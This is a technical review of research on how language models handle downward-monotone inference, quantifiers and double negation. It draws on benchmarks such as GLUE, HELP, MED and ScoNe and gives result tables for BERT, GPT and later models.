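Step 5 requires knowing which terms are more general. Programs often take this from WordNet, a dictionary database that links "cat" to the more general terms "feline", "mammal" and "animal". Substituting a correctly ranked term can still produce an unnatural sentence. Yanaka and colleagues used WordNet to build their pairs automatically, and when they checked 500 of them by hand, they found that 146 were unnatural. One replaced "You have no driving experience" with "You have no driving happening".

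A score on one of their "downward" categories may include some upward inferences. For example, they list a pair under "Down" that goes from "If there's no water, there's no whisky" to "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". "Water" is inside two reversals, and the step to the more general "facility" is upward. The category name presumably refers to the operators in the sentence.

### What double negation shares with quantifiers

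In "The market is not impossible to navigate", "possible" is inside two reversals, one from "im-" and one from "not", so its position is upward, like that of "boys" in the party example. Quantifiers can also cause reversals without a negative word. Icard and Moss show that "Everything which sees every cat runs" entails "Everything which sees every animal runs". "Cat" is in the restrictor of one "every", which is inside the restrictor of another. Anything that sees every animal also sees every cat, so it runs.

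Counting reversals also applies to quantifiers, which can be defined from one another with two negations. "Some dogs bark" means the same as "Not every dog fails to bark". In the longer sentence, "not" and "every" each reverse the direction of inference for "dog", and "not" and "fails to" each reverse it for "bark". Two reversals cancel, so both positions are upward, as in the table's row for "some".

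But two reversals that restore the upward direction do not always cancel as they do in "not impossible". In "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food", another example from Icard and Moss, "keen sense of smell" is also inside two reversals, from "no" and "without". A more general term can replace it, so the sentence entails that no aardvark without a sense of smell can find food. But deleting "no" and "without" would change the meaning.

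The two negations in GLUE's "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" do not cancel. "Flying" is inside both "never" and "not", so its position is upward and it can be replaced with the more general "moving". "Hummingbird" is inside only "never", so its position is downward and it can be replaced with a more specific term but not a more general one.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) use a simpler sign rule for plain negation in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They give an affirmative sentence the sign +1 and a negated one −1, then multiply the signs of the premise and the hypothesis. If both sentences describe the same event, a product of +1 means entailment and −1 means contradiction, so negating both sentences leaves the relation unchanged.

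They acknowledge that the rule fails on quantified negation. Given "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", it returns "unknown" because the subjects differ, although the sentences contradict each other. The rule does not compare the terms. "No one" is downward monotone in its restrictor and John is one of the people it covers, so the premise entails that John did not visit PlaceA. Double negation and quantifier inference therefore both require counting reversals, but quantifier inference also requires knowing which group contains which.

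### Monotonic logic and induction

Logicians also use "monotonic" in a different sense, to describe whole systems of reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a system as monotonic if any conclusion φ that follows from a set of premises Γ still follows from Γ together with any further premises Δ. Everyday default reasoning is not monotonic. From "Parakeets have two wings" and "Polly is a parakeet", a person would conclude that Polly has two wings, but would withdraw the conclusion on hearing that Polly lost a wing in an accident.

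Upward and downward monotonicity concern what happens when a term changes inside a sentence, whereas non-monotonic reasoning concerns what happens when premises are added. "Exactly five boxes contain books" is non-monotone in its scope, but reasoning about it is ordinary deduction, so adding premises cannot overturn a valid conclusion drawn from it.

Upward inference is deductive, although AL Jallad and colleagues call it induction in their 2025 survey and reserve "deductive" for the downward direction. Their upward example is that "I have a cat" entails "I have a pet". If having a cat counts as having a pet, the premise guarantees the conclusion, as in any deductive inference. An inductive inference would go from "Every cat I have met purrs" to "All cats purr", which could be false even if the premise is true.

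Their example of non-monotonicity is also mistaken. They observe that neither "I have a cat" nor "I have a rabbit" implies the other, but this is because neither animal is a kind of the other. The position after "I have a" is still upward monotone.

In the GLUE appendix, Wang and colleagues write that "pet" entails "pet squirrel", which in turn entails "happy pet squirrel". The entailments run the other way, since every pet squirrel is a pet but most pets are not squirrels. The examples that follow are correct. "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet", and they call "a" upward monotone. If "pet" entailed "pet squirrel", the same example would make "a" downward monotone, so the mistake seems to be confined to that one sentence and gives no reason to doubt the labels in the diagnostic set.

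## How language models do on downward inferences

In 2019, Yanaka and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on GLUE's 30 upward and 30 downward examples. It scored 50.4 on the upward examples and −67.5 on the downward ones, where guessing would score about 0. If the downward examples split evenly between entailment and neutral, and BERT used those two labels equally often, a score of −67.5 means it got about five of the 30 right, and swapping the two labels in all its answers would have made about 25 right.

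A score this far below zero means that BERT was applying the downward rule backwards instead of guessing. Two older recurrent networks in the same experiment scored −9.4 and −14.0 on the downward examples, which guessing could easily produce. They were also much weaker than BERT on the upward examples, scoring 22.2 and 14.9. BERT had learned more than they had about how specific and general sentences relate, but it applied that knowledge in the same direction to both upward and downward examples.

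### Adding downward examples to the training data

BERT had little chance to learn downward inferences from MultiNLI. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) found only 77 of them among the dataset's 392,702 training pairs. About 1,700 pairs have "no" or "never" in both sentences, but most of those are not downward inferences.

HELP was an attempt to fill this gap with automatically generated pairs. Its source was the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of sentences with detailed annotations of grammar and word meaning. The program worked in four steps:

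1. Pick sentences that contain an operator such as "every", "some", "no", "few" or "if", or the words "and" or "or".
2. Find the operator's arguments from the grammatical analysis and compute the polarity of each.
3. Replace a word in one of those positions with a more general or more specific one, or drop a modifier or one side of an "and" or "or". The polarity and the type of change determine the label.
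4. Swap the premise and the hypothesis to make a second pair, and label it neutral.

In one example pair, "Tom bought some Mexican sunflowers for Mary" entails "Tom bought some flowers for Mary". Swapping the two sentences makes the pair neutral. Of the dataset's roughly 36,000 pairs, 21,192 are downward and 7,784 are upward. The rest involve either non-monotone operators or the connectives "and" and "or".

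Yanaka and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and HELP together. For comparison, they tried adding 500,000 artificial pairs with several quantifiers each, such as "Every dwarf licks no rifle" and "No ugly dwarf licks some rifle". Those pairs never require knowing that one word is more general than another.

| BERT's training data | GLUE upward | GLUE downward | GLUE disjunction | MultiNLI accuracy |
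|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 50.4 | −67.5 | −6.1 | 84.6% |
| MultiNLI and artificial pairs | 59.6 | −49.3 | −18.8 | 78.4% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 67.0 | 29.8 | −4.1 | 84.4% |

Adding HELP to the training data raised the downward score by 97 points, improved the upward score too, and barely lowered MultiNLI accuracy. The artificial set was about fourteen times as large, but it raised the downward score by only 18 points and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by six. The content of the added pairs evidently mattered more than their number.

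The new downward score of 29.8 is still within the range that guessing can produce on 30 examples. Training on HELP clearly stopped BERT from applying the rule backwards, but there are too few GLUE examples to show that BERT learned the correct rule. On 80 FraCaS problems about quantifiers, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.8%, a gain of three problems.

Every model in the experiment, whether or not it was trained on HELP, got the same 68 GLUE and FraCaS problems wrong. In 44 of them the correct answer is neutral, but every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For example, "He is either in London or in Paris" does not entail "He is in London". In another 13 the hypothesis follows even though it contains a word or phrase that the premise lacks. HELP has about 21,000 pairs of these kinds, so Yanaka and colleagues suggested that a lack of training data might not be why they are hard.

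### A failing example worked through

One of the 13 has the premise "I don't want to have to keep entertaining people" and the hypothesis "I don't want to have to keep entertaining people who don't value my time". The polarity procedure gives the following result:

- The operator that matters is the first "don't", which reverses the direction of everything after it. "Want to", "have to" and "keep" leave the direction alone.
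- "People" is therefore inside one reversal, and its position is downward.
- "People who don't value my time" is more specific than "people", so the hypothesis follows.

Every model rejected the inference, which would be correct if the position were upward. The models may have ignored the first "don't", or they may have counted both. The second "don't" is inside the new phrase and affects only "value my time", but counting it as well would give two reversals and make the position seem upward.

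A different set of failures points to the first possibility, at least for quantifiers. In the larger test described next, 148 of the 394 problems that every model got wrong contain the downward quantifier "few". Replacing "few" with the upward quantifier "a few" did not change BERT's answers, and neither did deleting "few" altogether. BERT therefore failed at the first step of the procedure in those sentences.

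A careful reader could dispute the label on the example about entertaining people, because "want" does not always preserve direction. Someone who doesn't want to own a car, for instance, might still want to own a free one. Such disputes are one reason not to rely on a handful of sentences.

### The MED test

The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka and colleagues released later in 2019, has 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone pairs, each labeled entailment or non-entailment.

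Most of the pairs came from crowd workers. A program marked the polarity of each phrase in a sentence, and workers wrote three more specific versions of one underlined phrase. The program labelled the resulting 15,339 pairs by polarity. Three other workers then judged each pair, and the researchers kept the 3,354 on which all three agreed with the program's label. Swapping the two sentences where possible brought the total to 4,068. Another 1,314 pairs came from linguistics publications, GLUE and FraCaS. Because the researchers kept only crowdsourced pairs with unanimous labels, disputed labels are a less plausible explanation for a model's errors on them than for its errors on GLUE.

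| System | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label in each column | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% |

BERT's 22.8% on 3,270 pairs is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, and the margin of error is under two points. This confirms on a large sample what the 30 GLUE examples had suggested. BERT did poorly on both parts of the test, scoring 21.2% on the crowdsourced downward pairs and 33.8% on those from publications.

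The sum of a model's upward and downward accuracies shows how much it uses operators such as "no". A model that relies only on which sentence is more specific, and ignores the operators, will be right in one direction about as often as it is wrong in the other, so its total will be about 100. BERT trained on MultiNLI has a total of 105.5, so the operators made almost no difference to its answers. With HELP added to the training data, the total is 146.3. A version of BERT that was trained on the same data but saw only the hypotheses scored 41.1% overall, compared with 71.6% for the full model, so giveaways in the hypotheses don't account for the gain.

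When Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 HELP pairs with different proportions of upward and downward examples, it did better on whichever direction was in the majority and worse on the other. They suggest that MultiNLI's many ordinary pairs help preserve performance on upward inferences when HELP is added to the training data.

MED's tags for particular constructions show more precisely what BERT had learned:

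| Type of pair | Number | MultiNLI only | With HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, adding or removing "or" | 96 | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward, adding or removing "or" | 138 | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Upward, inside two reversals | 240 | 74.2% | 28.7% |
| Downward, with "if" or similar | 120 | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Downward, no word knowledge needed | 2,793 | 18.8% | 71.2% |

Adding words to a phrase usually makes it more specific, but adding an alternative with "or" makes it more general. "Every man sang" therefore entails "Every man sang or danced" (upward), and "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold" (downward). BERT nearly always failed on upward pairs with "or" and usually succeeded on downward ones. Its rule was therefore closer to "a shorter sentence follows from a longer one" than to upward inference.

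Training on HELP replaced that rule with a better but still incomplete one. In "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", the phrase "tall man" is inside two reversals, so the sentence entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Accuracy on such pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7% after training on HELP. This is what one would expect if BERT had learned that a negative word or "every" reverses the inference, but not that two reversals cancel out. The earlier 74.2% was not evidence of understanding either, since a model that ignores operators gets these pairs right by default. HELP also hardly changed how BERT handled conditionals, although "if", "when" and "unless" were among the operators the program looked for.

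The last row of the table weakens the earlier suggestion that more training data would not help with downward inferences that depend on modifiers and added phrases. Training on HELP made no difference on the 68 problems that every model missed, but it raised accuracy by 52 points on 2,793 downward pairs that need no knowledge of word meanings.

NeuralLog, a program that explicitly follows the polarity procedure, does much better than BERT. *Monotonicity Reasoning in the Age of Neural Foundation Models* (Chen and Gao, 2023) describes how it marks the polarity of every word in the premise and then searches for a series of permitted replacements that leads to the hypothesis. It uses transformers to recognise paraphrases and to pick, at each step, the sentences closest to the hypothesis. NeuralLog got 91.4% of MED's upward pairs and 93.9% of its downward pairs right. The comparison slightly favours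 NeuralLog, because a similar polarity program had supplied the labels for the crowdsourced pairs. Still, the result shows that the test can be solved by applying the rules consistently.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4

Much larger models did not necessarily do better. Chen and Gao prompted two OpenAI models with 175 billion parameters on a test that combines MED with other monotonicity pairs. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 48.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.9%, where chance is 50%. With sixteen examples of each label, they scored 51.6% and 58.7%. Chen and Gao call this random performance, but GPT-3 could instead have done well on upward pairs and badly on downward ones, as BERT did when it scored 44.7% on all of MED but 82.7% on the upward pairs.

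In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) took 100 entailment and 100 non-entailment pairs from MED and asked each model whether the second text was true, false or neutral given the first. They counted only "neutral" as correct for the non-entailment pairs. "False" would also be correct under MED's labels, so the last column adds those answers.

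| | Entailment pairs: "true" | Non-entailment pairs: "neutral" | Non-entailment pairs: "neutral" or "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 28% | 78% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 35% | 54% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 39% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70% | 56% | 67% |

All the models scored far below people. The June version of GPT-4 accepted many more valid inferences than the March version but also many more invalid ones, and their average accuracy was almost identical (63% and 63.5% on the stricter scoring). The update seems to have made GPT-4 more likely to answer "true" without making it much better at distinguishing valid inferences from invalid ones. Each group mixes upward and downward pairs, so none of these figures measures downward inference alone.

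ChatGPT's results also depended on the prompt. Basmov and colleagues had it rephrase their question in two ways. Its accuracy on the entailment pairs rose from 43% to 68% with the first rewording and to 65% with the second, but with the first, its accuracy on the non-entailment pairs fell from 42% to 8%.

Asking ChatGPT to think step by step raised its accuracy on the non-entailment pairs from 42% to 53% and left its accuracy on the entailment pairs almost unchanged, at 44%. But it wrongly answered "true" to 39% of the non-entailment pairs, up from 37%. The improvement came from answering "neutral" where it had previously answered "false", which raises the three-way score but doesn't make it better at deciding whether the hypothesis follows.

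Some of ChatGPT's written reasoning was sound. It correctly made a downward inference in the restrictor of "all", concluding from "all philosophers are mortal" that all Hegelians are mortal because Hegelians are a subset of philosophers. In another case, the label is open to question. MED labels "I don't eat chicken skin at any cost" as following from "I don't eat chicken skin". ChatGPT answered "neutral" because "at any cost" suggests a stronger refusal, and Basmov and colleagues thought this made sense.

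### A preference for "more than" over "less than"

In a later experiment, Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, tested for a preference between upward and downward meanings without using sentence pairs. Models saw 20 solved examples of a hidden concept, either "more than" or "less than" some fraction, and had to answer a new question of the same kind. In a typical example, Alice has 8 of 15 boxes, the question is whether she has "the desired quantity" of them, and the answer is yes. "More than half" is upward monotone in its scope and "less than half" is downward. In a second version, the question stated the concept.

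The models were two sizes of OLMo 2 and one of K2, all with published training data. For the fraction one half, their accuracy was:

| Model | Hidden "more than" | Hidden "less than" | Stated "more than" | Stated "less than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 77.2% | 41.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 90.6% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| K2 65B | 92.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

The correct answer was yes for half of the 500 test questions on each concept, so guessing would score 50%. The smaller OLMo model scored below 50% on "less than" at all five fractions in Wang's table, from one half to one sixth. It had therefore learned something from the examples but often applied it backwards, as BERT did with downward inference. When the question stated the concept, the gap almost disappeared for the two larger models and shrank to seven points for the smallest.

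Wang attributes the result to a bias towards simpler concepts, since "less than half" contains a hidden negation that makes it logically more complex. But the result could also arise if the models associated large quantities with "yes" for reasons unrelated to monotonicity, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The result does suggest that a model can interpret a downward quantifier correctly and still lean towards the upward one when it has to infer the meaning itself.

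### Reasoning models and the limits of the record

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, have scored higher on HELP than GPT-4. *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of logic tests later updated with newer models, reports 46.0% for GPT-4, 63.7% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 62.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 61.5% for QwQ-32B. Liu, Teng and colleagues conclude that even the best models struggle with monotonicity or negation.

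HELP is a poor test for this purpose because Yanaka and colleagues built it as training data and kept the unnatural pairs, which made up 29% of their sample. These pairs alone don't explain scores of 62% to 64%, since a model that got all of them wrong and every other pair right would score about 71%. Some natural pairs may also be mislabeled, because a program assigned the labels. Liu and colleagues give no human score for HELP and don't separate upward from downward pairs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from downward inference.

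Fine-tuning gives much higher scores on narrower tests. ScoNe-NLI is a benchmark that varies how many negations a sentence contains and whether they apply to the word that changes. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that BERT-large, after fine-tuning on ScoNe-NLI's training pairs, got 98.5% of test pairs right when one negation applied to the changed word, and 97.5% when two did. RoBERTa-large, a similar network with improved pretraining, got 100% in every category. These networks can learn that one negation reverses the direction of inference and a second restores it, at least for sentences like those they trained on.

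There appear to be no published scores for 2026 frontier models on downward inference alone, with or without written reasoning. The nearest evidence for recent models comes from syllogisms. "All philosophers are mortal; all Hegelians are philosophers; therefore all Hegelians are mortal" is a downward inference in which one premise states which group contains the other. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on judging whether 160 syllogisms were valid. Six scored above 95%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Others did much worse, including a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next that recognised only 42.8% of the valid syllogisms. The best of these models could therefore make this kind of inference almost perfectly when the text stated how the groups were related. In MED, the model often has to supply that relation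 itself and work out the direction of the inference from ordinary sentences.

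## Negation and double negation

A model can treat two negations as cancelling only if it responds to one, so this section starts with the evidence on single negation. Much of that evidence comes from fill-in-the-blank tests, which compare a model's predictions for the same blank with and without the negation.

### One negation

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT is not*, borrowed test sentences from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The tests checked which words BERT predicted and whether their probabilities changed when the meaning did. BERT was good at naming a noun's category and was somewhat sensitive to who did what to whom, but it clearly failed on negation. These results suggest that BERT could complete "A parakeet is a" with "bird" but did not adjust its predictions properly for "A parakeet is not a". Ettinger warned that the test sets were small.

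Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, compared pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" and found that pretrained models did not properly distinguish them. The models also tended to fill the gap with a word from the text just before it.

The prompt "Birds cannot ___" has no obvious right answer. People write "birds cannot fly" about kiwis or birds with clipped wings, and they hardly ever write "birds cannot drive". A model that predicts what people write could therefore fill the gap with "fly" even if it processes "cannot" correctly.

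Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested whether larger models that predict the next word handle negation better. One of their tests has 3,360 statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong completions ("painkiller", "medicine"). The error rate is the combined probability of the wrong completions among the model's top few words, divided by the combined probability of all those top words. If a model's top three words are "medicine" (20%), "food" (10%) and "toy" (10%), only "medicine" is on the list, so the error rate is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

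With this prompt, GPT-Neo models of every size scored below 0.15, where lower is better, and the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. Truong and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because they memorise more of their training text. However, the score penalises only the listed words, so "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of Tuesday" would count as a success, and a small model may produce more such nonsense.

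A second prompt gave stronger evidence by putting the true statement first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". The first sentence supplies the one wrong answer, "medicine", yet the error rate rose sharply because the models repeated it.

The same models did no better when the task was to classify:

- On 2,000 word pairs, half of them opposites (such as "superiority" and "inferiority") and half synonyms, accuracy stayed around 50%. A fine-tuned BERT had reached 92.5%.
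- On three sets of sentence pairs that depend on negation, accuracy was generally below chance. Larger models did no better, and neither did a prompt stating that the question required reasoning about negation.

Truong and colleagues also tested GPT-3, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions) and Google's FLAN-T5. Only the latest instruction-trained model scored above chance on inference. One of the three test sets also covers monotonicity, with pairs like "The man does not own a dog" and "The man does not own a mammal", so a model that detects "not" but gets the direction of the inference wrong would fail on those pairs too.

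### Which double negatives cancel

In classical logic, "it is not the case that it is not the case that p" is equivalent to p for any sentence p. In ordinary English, the second negation is usually a prefix or a word elsewhere in the sentence, and whether the two cancel depends on what each applies to.

| Sentence | What it means | Do the negations cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| The market is not impossible to navigate. | It is possible to navigate. | Yes |
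| She is not unhappy. | She is happy or somewhere in the middle. | Only in part |
| No vi a nadie. (Spanish, word for word "I didn't see nobody") | I didn't see anyone. | No, they make one negation |
| I have never seen a hummingbird not flying. | Every hummingbird I have seen was flying. | No |
| The man who wasn't invited wasn't angry. | Two separate denials. | No |

Anything that is not "possible" is "impossible", and vice versa, so denying one asserts the other. But a person can be neither "happy" nor "unhappy", so although "She is happy" entails "She is not unhappy", "She is not unhappy" neither entails nor contradicts "She is happy". In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of pair immediate antonyms and the second kind polar antonyms.

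"Not unhappy" and "not unattractive" are examples of litotes, a figure of speech that makes a point by denying its opposite. Litotes often suggests more than it states. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, describe "not un-" as denying the lower end of the scale, and read "not unattractive" as suggesting better than average looks. Their test suite, NaN-NLI, covers several related constructions. "Not a little confusion" means a lot of confusion. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", "not" applies only to the opening phrase, so she did feel betrayed.

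Suppose a test item asks whether "He is happy" follows from "He is not unhappy". A model that answers "neutral" is correct by the strict standard, but a test builder who assumes that two negations always cancel would mark it wrong. Items like "not impossible" avoid this problem.

Several languages and dialects use two negative words for a single negation, which linguists call negative concord. Vatsa, Bharati and colleagues (2025), in *From No to Know*, give the Spanish example in the table, the Italian "Non ho detto niente" ("I didn't say anything") and the African American English "I ain't got no money". They think the construction could confuse multilingual models, although they did not test this. They also use "double negation" for a category in which the second negative reinforces the first. In GLUE's diagnostic set, the two negatives in a double negation typically cancel, so scores under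 the same name can measure opposite rules.

The hummingbird sentence is the GLUE item that carries the double negation tag although its negations do not cancel. Cancelling them would give "I have seen a hummingbird flying", which is wrong, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird at all can truthfully say the original sentence. In logical notation, with H for being a hummingbird, S for having been seen by the speaker and F for flying at the time, the sentence is

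¬∃x (H(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ ¬F(x)), which is equivalent to ∀x ((H(x) ∧ S(x)) → F(x)).

The second formula says that every hummingbird the speaker has seen was flying. If there were none, it is automatically true.

The item depends on downward monotonicity, as "no pet squirrels" does. A model can therefore answer it correctly without any ability to cancel negations, so GLUE's double-negation scores partly measure how well models handle monotonicity.

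### Two negations that may or may not apply

A better test keeps the nouns fixed and varies only the negations. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) does this with 1,202 sentence pairs, each written in six versions. In every version of the pair below, the hypothesis replaces "horse" with the more specific "racehorse".

| Version | Premise (shortened) | Does the hypothesis follow? |
|---|---|---|
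| No negation | The cowboy fell off a horse. | No |
| One, doesn't apply | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | No |
| Two, neither applies | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | No |
| Two, both apply | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | No |
| One, applies | The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Yes |
| Two, one applies | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | Yes |

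The answer changes only when exactly one negation applies to the falling. The answers are reversed for pairs that go from the specific word to the general one. With two possible labels, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

She and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on different data. They also prompted InstructGPT in six ways, with and without solved examples. The table gives InstructGPT's best result, which came from a prompt that included solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

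| Version | A program that ignores negation | DeBERTa, general NLI data | DeBERTa, plus MoNLI | InstructGPT, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 100% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| One, doesn't apply | 100% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| Two, neither applies | 100% | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Two, both apply | 100% | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| One, applies | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 69% |
| Two, one applies | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 43% |

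DeBERTa with general NLI training behaved almost exactly like a program that ignores negation. Its 91% score on sentences where both negations apply doesn't show that it can cancel them, since ignoring both gives the same answer.

MoNLI is a training set in which a single negation reverses the inference. After training on it, DeBERTa got nearly every item right except those where both negations apply, where it scored 8.9%. One would expect this pattern from a model that reverses the inference whenever any negation applies, instead of only when exactly one does. So DeBERTa had learned to tell which negations matter, at least in these sentences, and failed only at combining two. BERT did something similar on phrases inside two reversals after training on HELP.

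Training on MED instead of MoNLI gave a similar but weaker result, with a score of 58.9% where both negations apply. After She and colleagues added ScoNe's training examples, DeBERTa scored 100% on all six versions, with nouns it hadn't seen in training. The nearly perfect 2026 results for BERT and RoBERTa came from the same kind of training.

InstructGPT's best overall accuracy was 82%, but a program that ignores negation would get two thirds of the items right. For four of the six prompts, adding solved examples made InstructGPT behave more like that program. Its accuracy fell on items with one applicable negation, in one case from 66% to 36%, and rose on items where both negations apply.

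She et al. then tried a task closer to what InstructGPT learned in pretraining: continuing a story. In one story, Glen "is not a fan of learning math" and finds out that his new school requires calculus. In a second version he is a fan, and in a third he "isn't just a fan" but obsessive. There were 74 such sets of three. InstructGPT's continuations made sense 92% of the time without solved examples and 95% with them. When the negation mattered, they made sense at least 90% of the time.

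That is a large improvement, and it suggests that some of the failure on sentence pairs came from the format. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty, since many continuations of Glen's story are acceptable while a sentence pair has one right answer. The researchers also judged the continuations themselves. The stories show that the model is sensitive to negation, but not that it can work out the direction of an inference, and none of them requires cancelling two negations.

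To combine two negations, a model must be able to tell which words each one applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested this step on its own with two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and a sentence with its negation marked, and the model had to identify the words in the negation's scope. For "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

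Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 76.0% when it had to copy out the words in the negation's scope, 69.8% when it had to bracket them, 32.6% when it had to give only the last one, and 0% when it had to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. Simple baselines got about 56%. The model's grasp of scope can't have changed between formats, so the lower scores must partly reflect trouble with the output format. Even in the best format, it got about a quarter of the sentences wrong, in text with a single marked negation. However, a 4-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to the large models of the same year.

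### Repeating "it is not true that"

*It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners* (Sullivan, 2024) extends double negation to longer chains by putting "it is not true that" in front of a hypothesis one or more times. An odd number of repetitions swaps entailment and contradiction, while an even number leaves the label unchanged. Neutral pairs stay neutral either way. To account for the added negations, the model only has to tell whether their count is odd or even, a problem called parity.

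The six models were versions of RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa that already did well on ordinary NLI. Sullivan tested them first as they were and then after fine-tuning on up to one, two or three repetitions. Each test used more repetitions than the model had trained on. The averages were:

| Repetitions in the test | No extra training | Trained on 1 | Trained on 1 and 2 | Trained on 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
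| 2 | 72% | 39% | – | – |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 32% | – |
| 4 | 84% | 39% | 95% | 35% |
| 5 | 32% | 82% | 32% | 91% |
| 6 | 86% | 43% | 95% | 35% |

The models were not guessing, although Sullivan describes the low scores in the first column as close to random chance. A third of the items are neutral and keep their label under any number of negations. A model that ignores the prefix will get only those items right when the number of negations is odd, scoring about 33%, and will do well when the number is even. The scores in the column follow this pattern.

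Training on one repetition reversed the pattern, because the models now treated any number of repetitions as one. After training on one and two, they treated three or more as two, and after training on one to three, they treated longer chains as three. In each case, the models seem to have learned the answer for the longest chain they had seen and given it for all longer chains.

Two of the three RoBERTa models stopped showing this pattern after training on up to four repetitions, scoring 89% and 79% on five. The third did so only after training on up to five. All three then scored at least 91% on six, while BART and DeBERTa stayed near 30%.

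Sullivan then tested the RoBERTa models on "it is false that", which means practically the same thing. One model failed from three repetitions on and the other two got much worse at five, so they had learned a rule about one string of words. Sullivan also measured the cosine similarity between the models' internal vectors for "not true" and "false", where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The similarity was 0.996 in all three models before the extra training, and 0.268, 0.712 and 0.646 afterwards. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the training made the models forget how alike the two phrases are. But the vectors may have been so close before the extra training because the models made little use of either phrase.

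People don't write "it is not true that" five times in a row, so a model's failure at that length is very weak evidence about how it reads ordinary text. The untrained models' tendency to ignore the phrase matters more. Sullivan tested only these two prefixes and did not test models that process text from left to right, such as GPT or Llama.

### Models of 2026

No published study appears to test plain double negation, such as "not impossible", on the frontier models of 2026. The closest studies test single negations in different wordings, prohibitions, and chains of "not" in formal rules.

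In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, then he will probably be there. They asked some questions plainly ("Is it correct that...?") and negated others, either with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") or with a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"). The answer key gives both negated forms the same answer. The models mostly had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

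Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". The strongest models had some of the largest gaps. The right-hand column of this table shows what the scores for "not" would be if the answer key were reversed, and was not in the study.

| Model | "Incorrect", "invalid" | "Not correct", "not valid" | "Not", with the key reversed |
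|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% | 55.4% |

Reversing the answer key is worth considering because "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" usually sounds like a request for agreement, and a person who thinks he will be there says "yes". Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity. With the key reversed, the two Claude models score about as high on "not" as on "incorrect", so they may have understood the question in its everyday sense. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma, which scores much lower on "not" under either key.

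Reading the question as a request for agreement doesn't explain every result either. "Is it not probable that...?" can also be read that way, but accuracy on it was 56.5%, much the same as for "incorrect". Accuracy on "Does it not follow that...?" was 29.2%. The effect therefore depends on the exact phrase, and a benchmark that uses only one could make the same model look competent or incompetent, depending on the phrase.

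The study also found that many models leaned heavily towards answering "yes" or towards answering "no", a problem unrelated to negation. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" and on questions with the answer "no", and used the lower of the two as its score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%.

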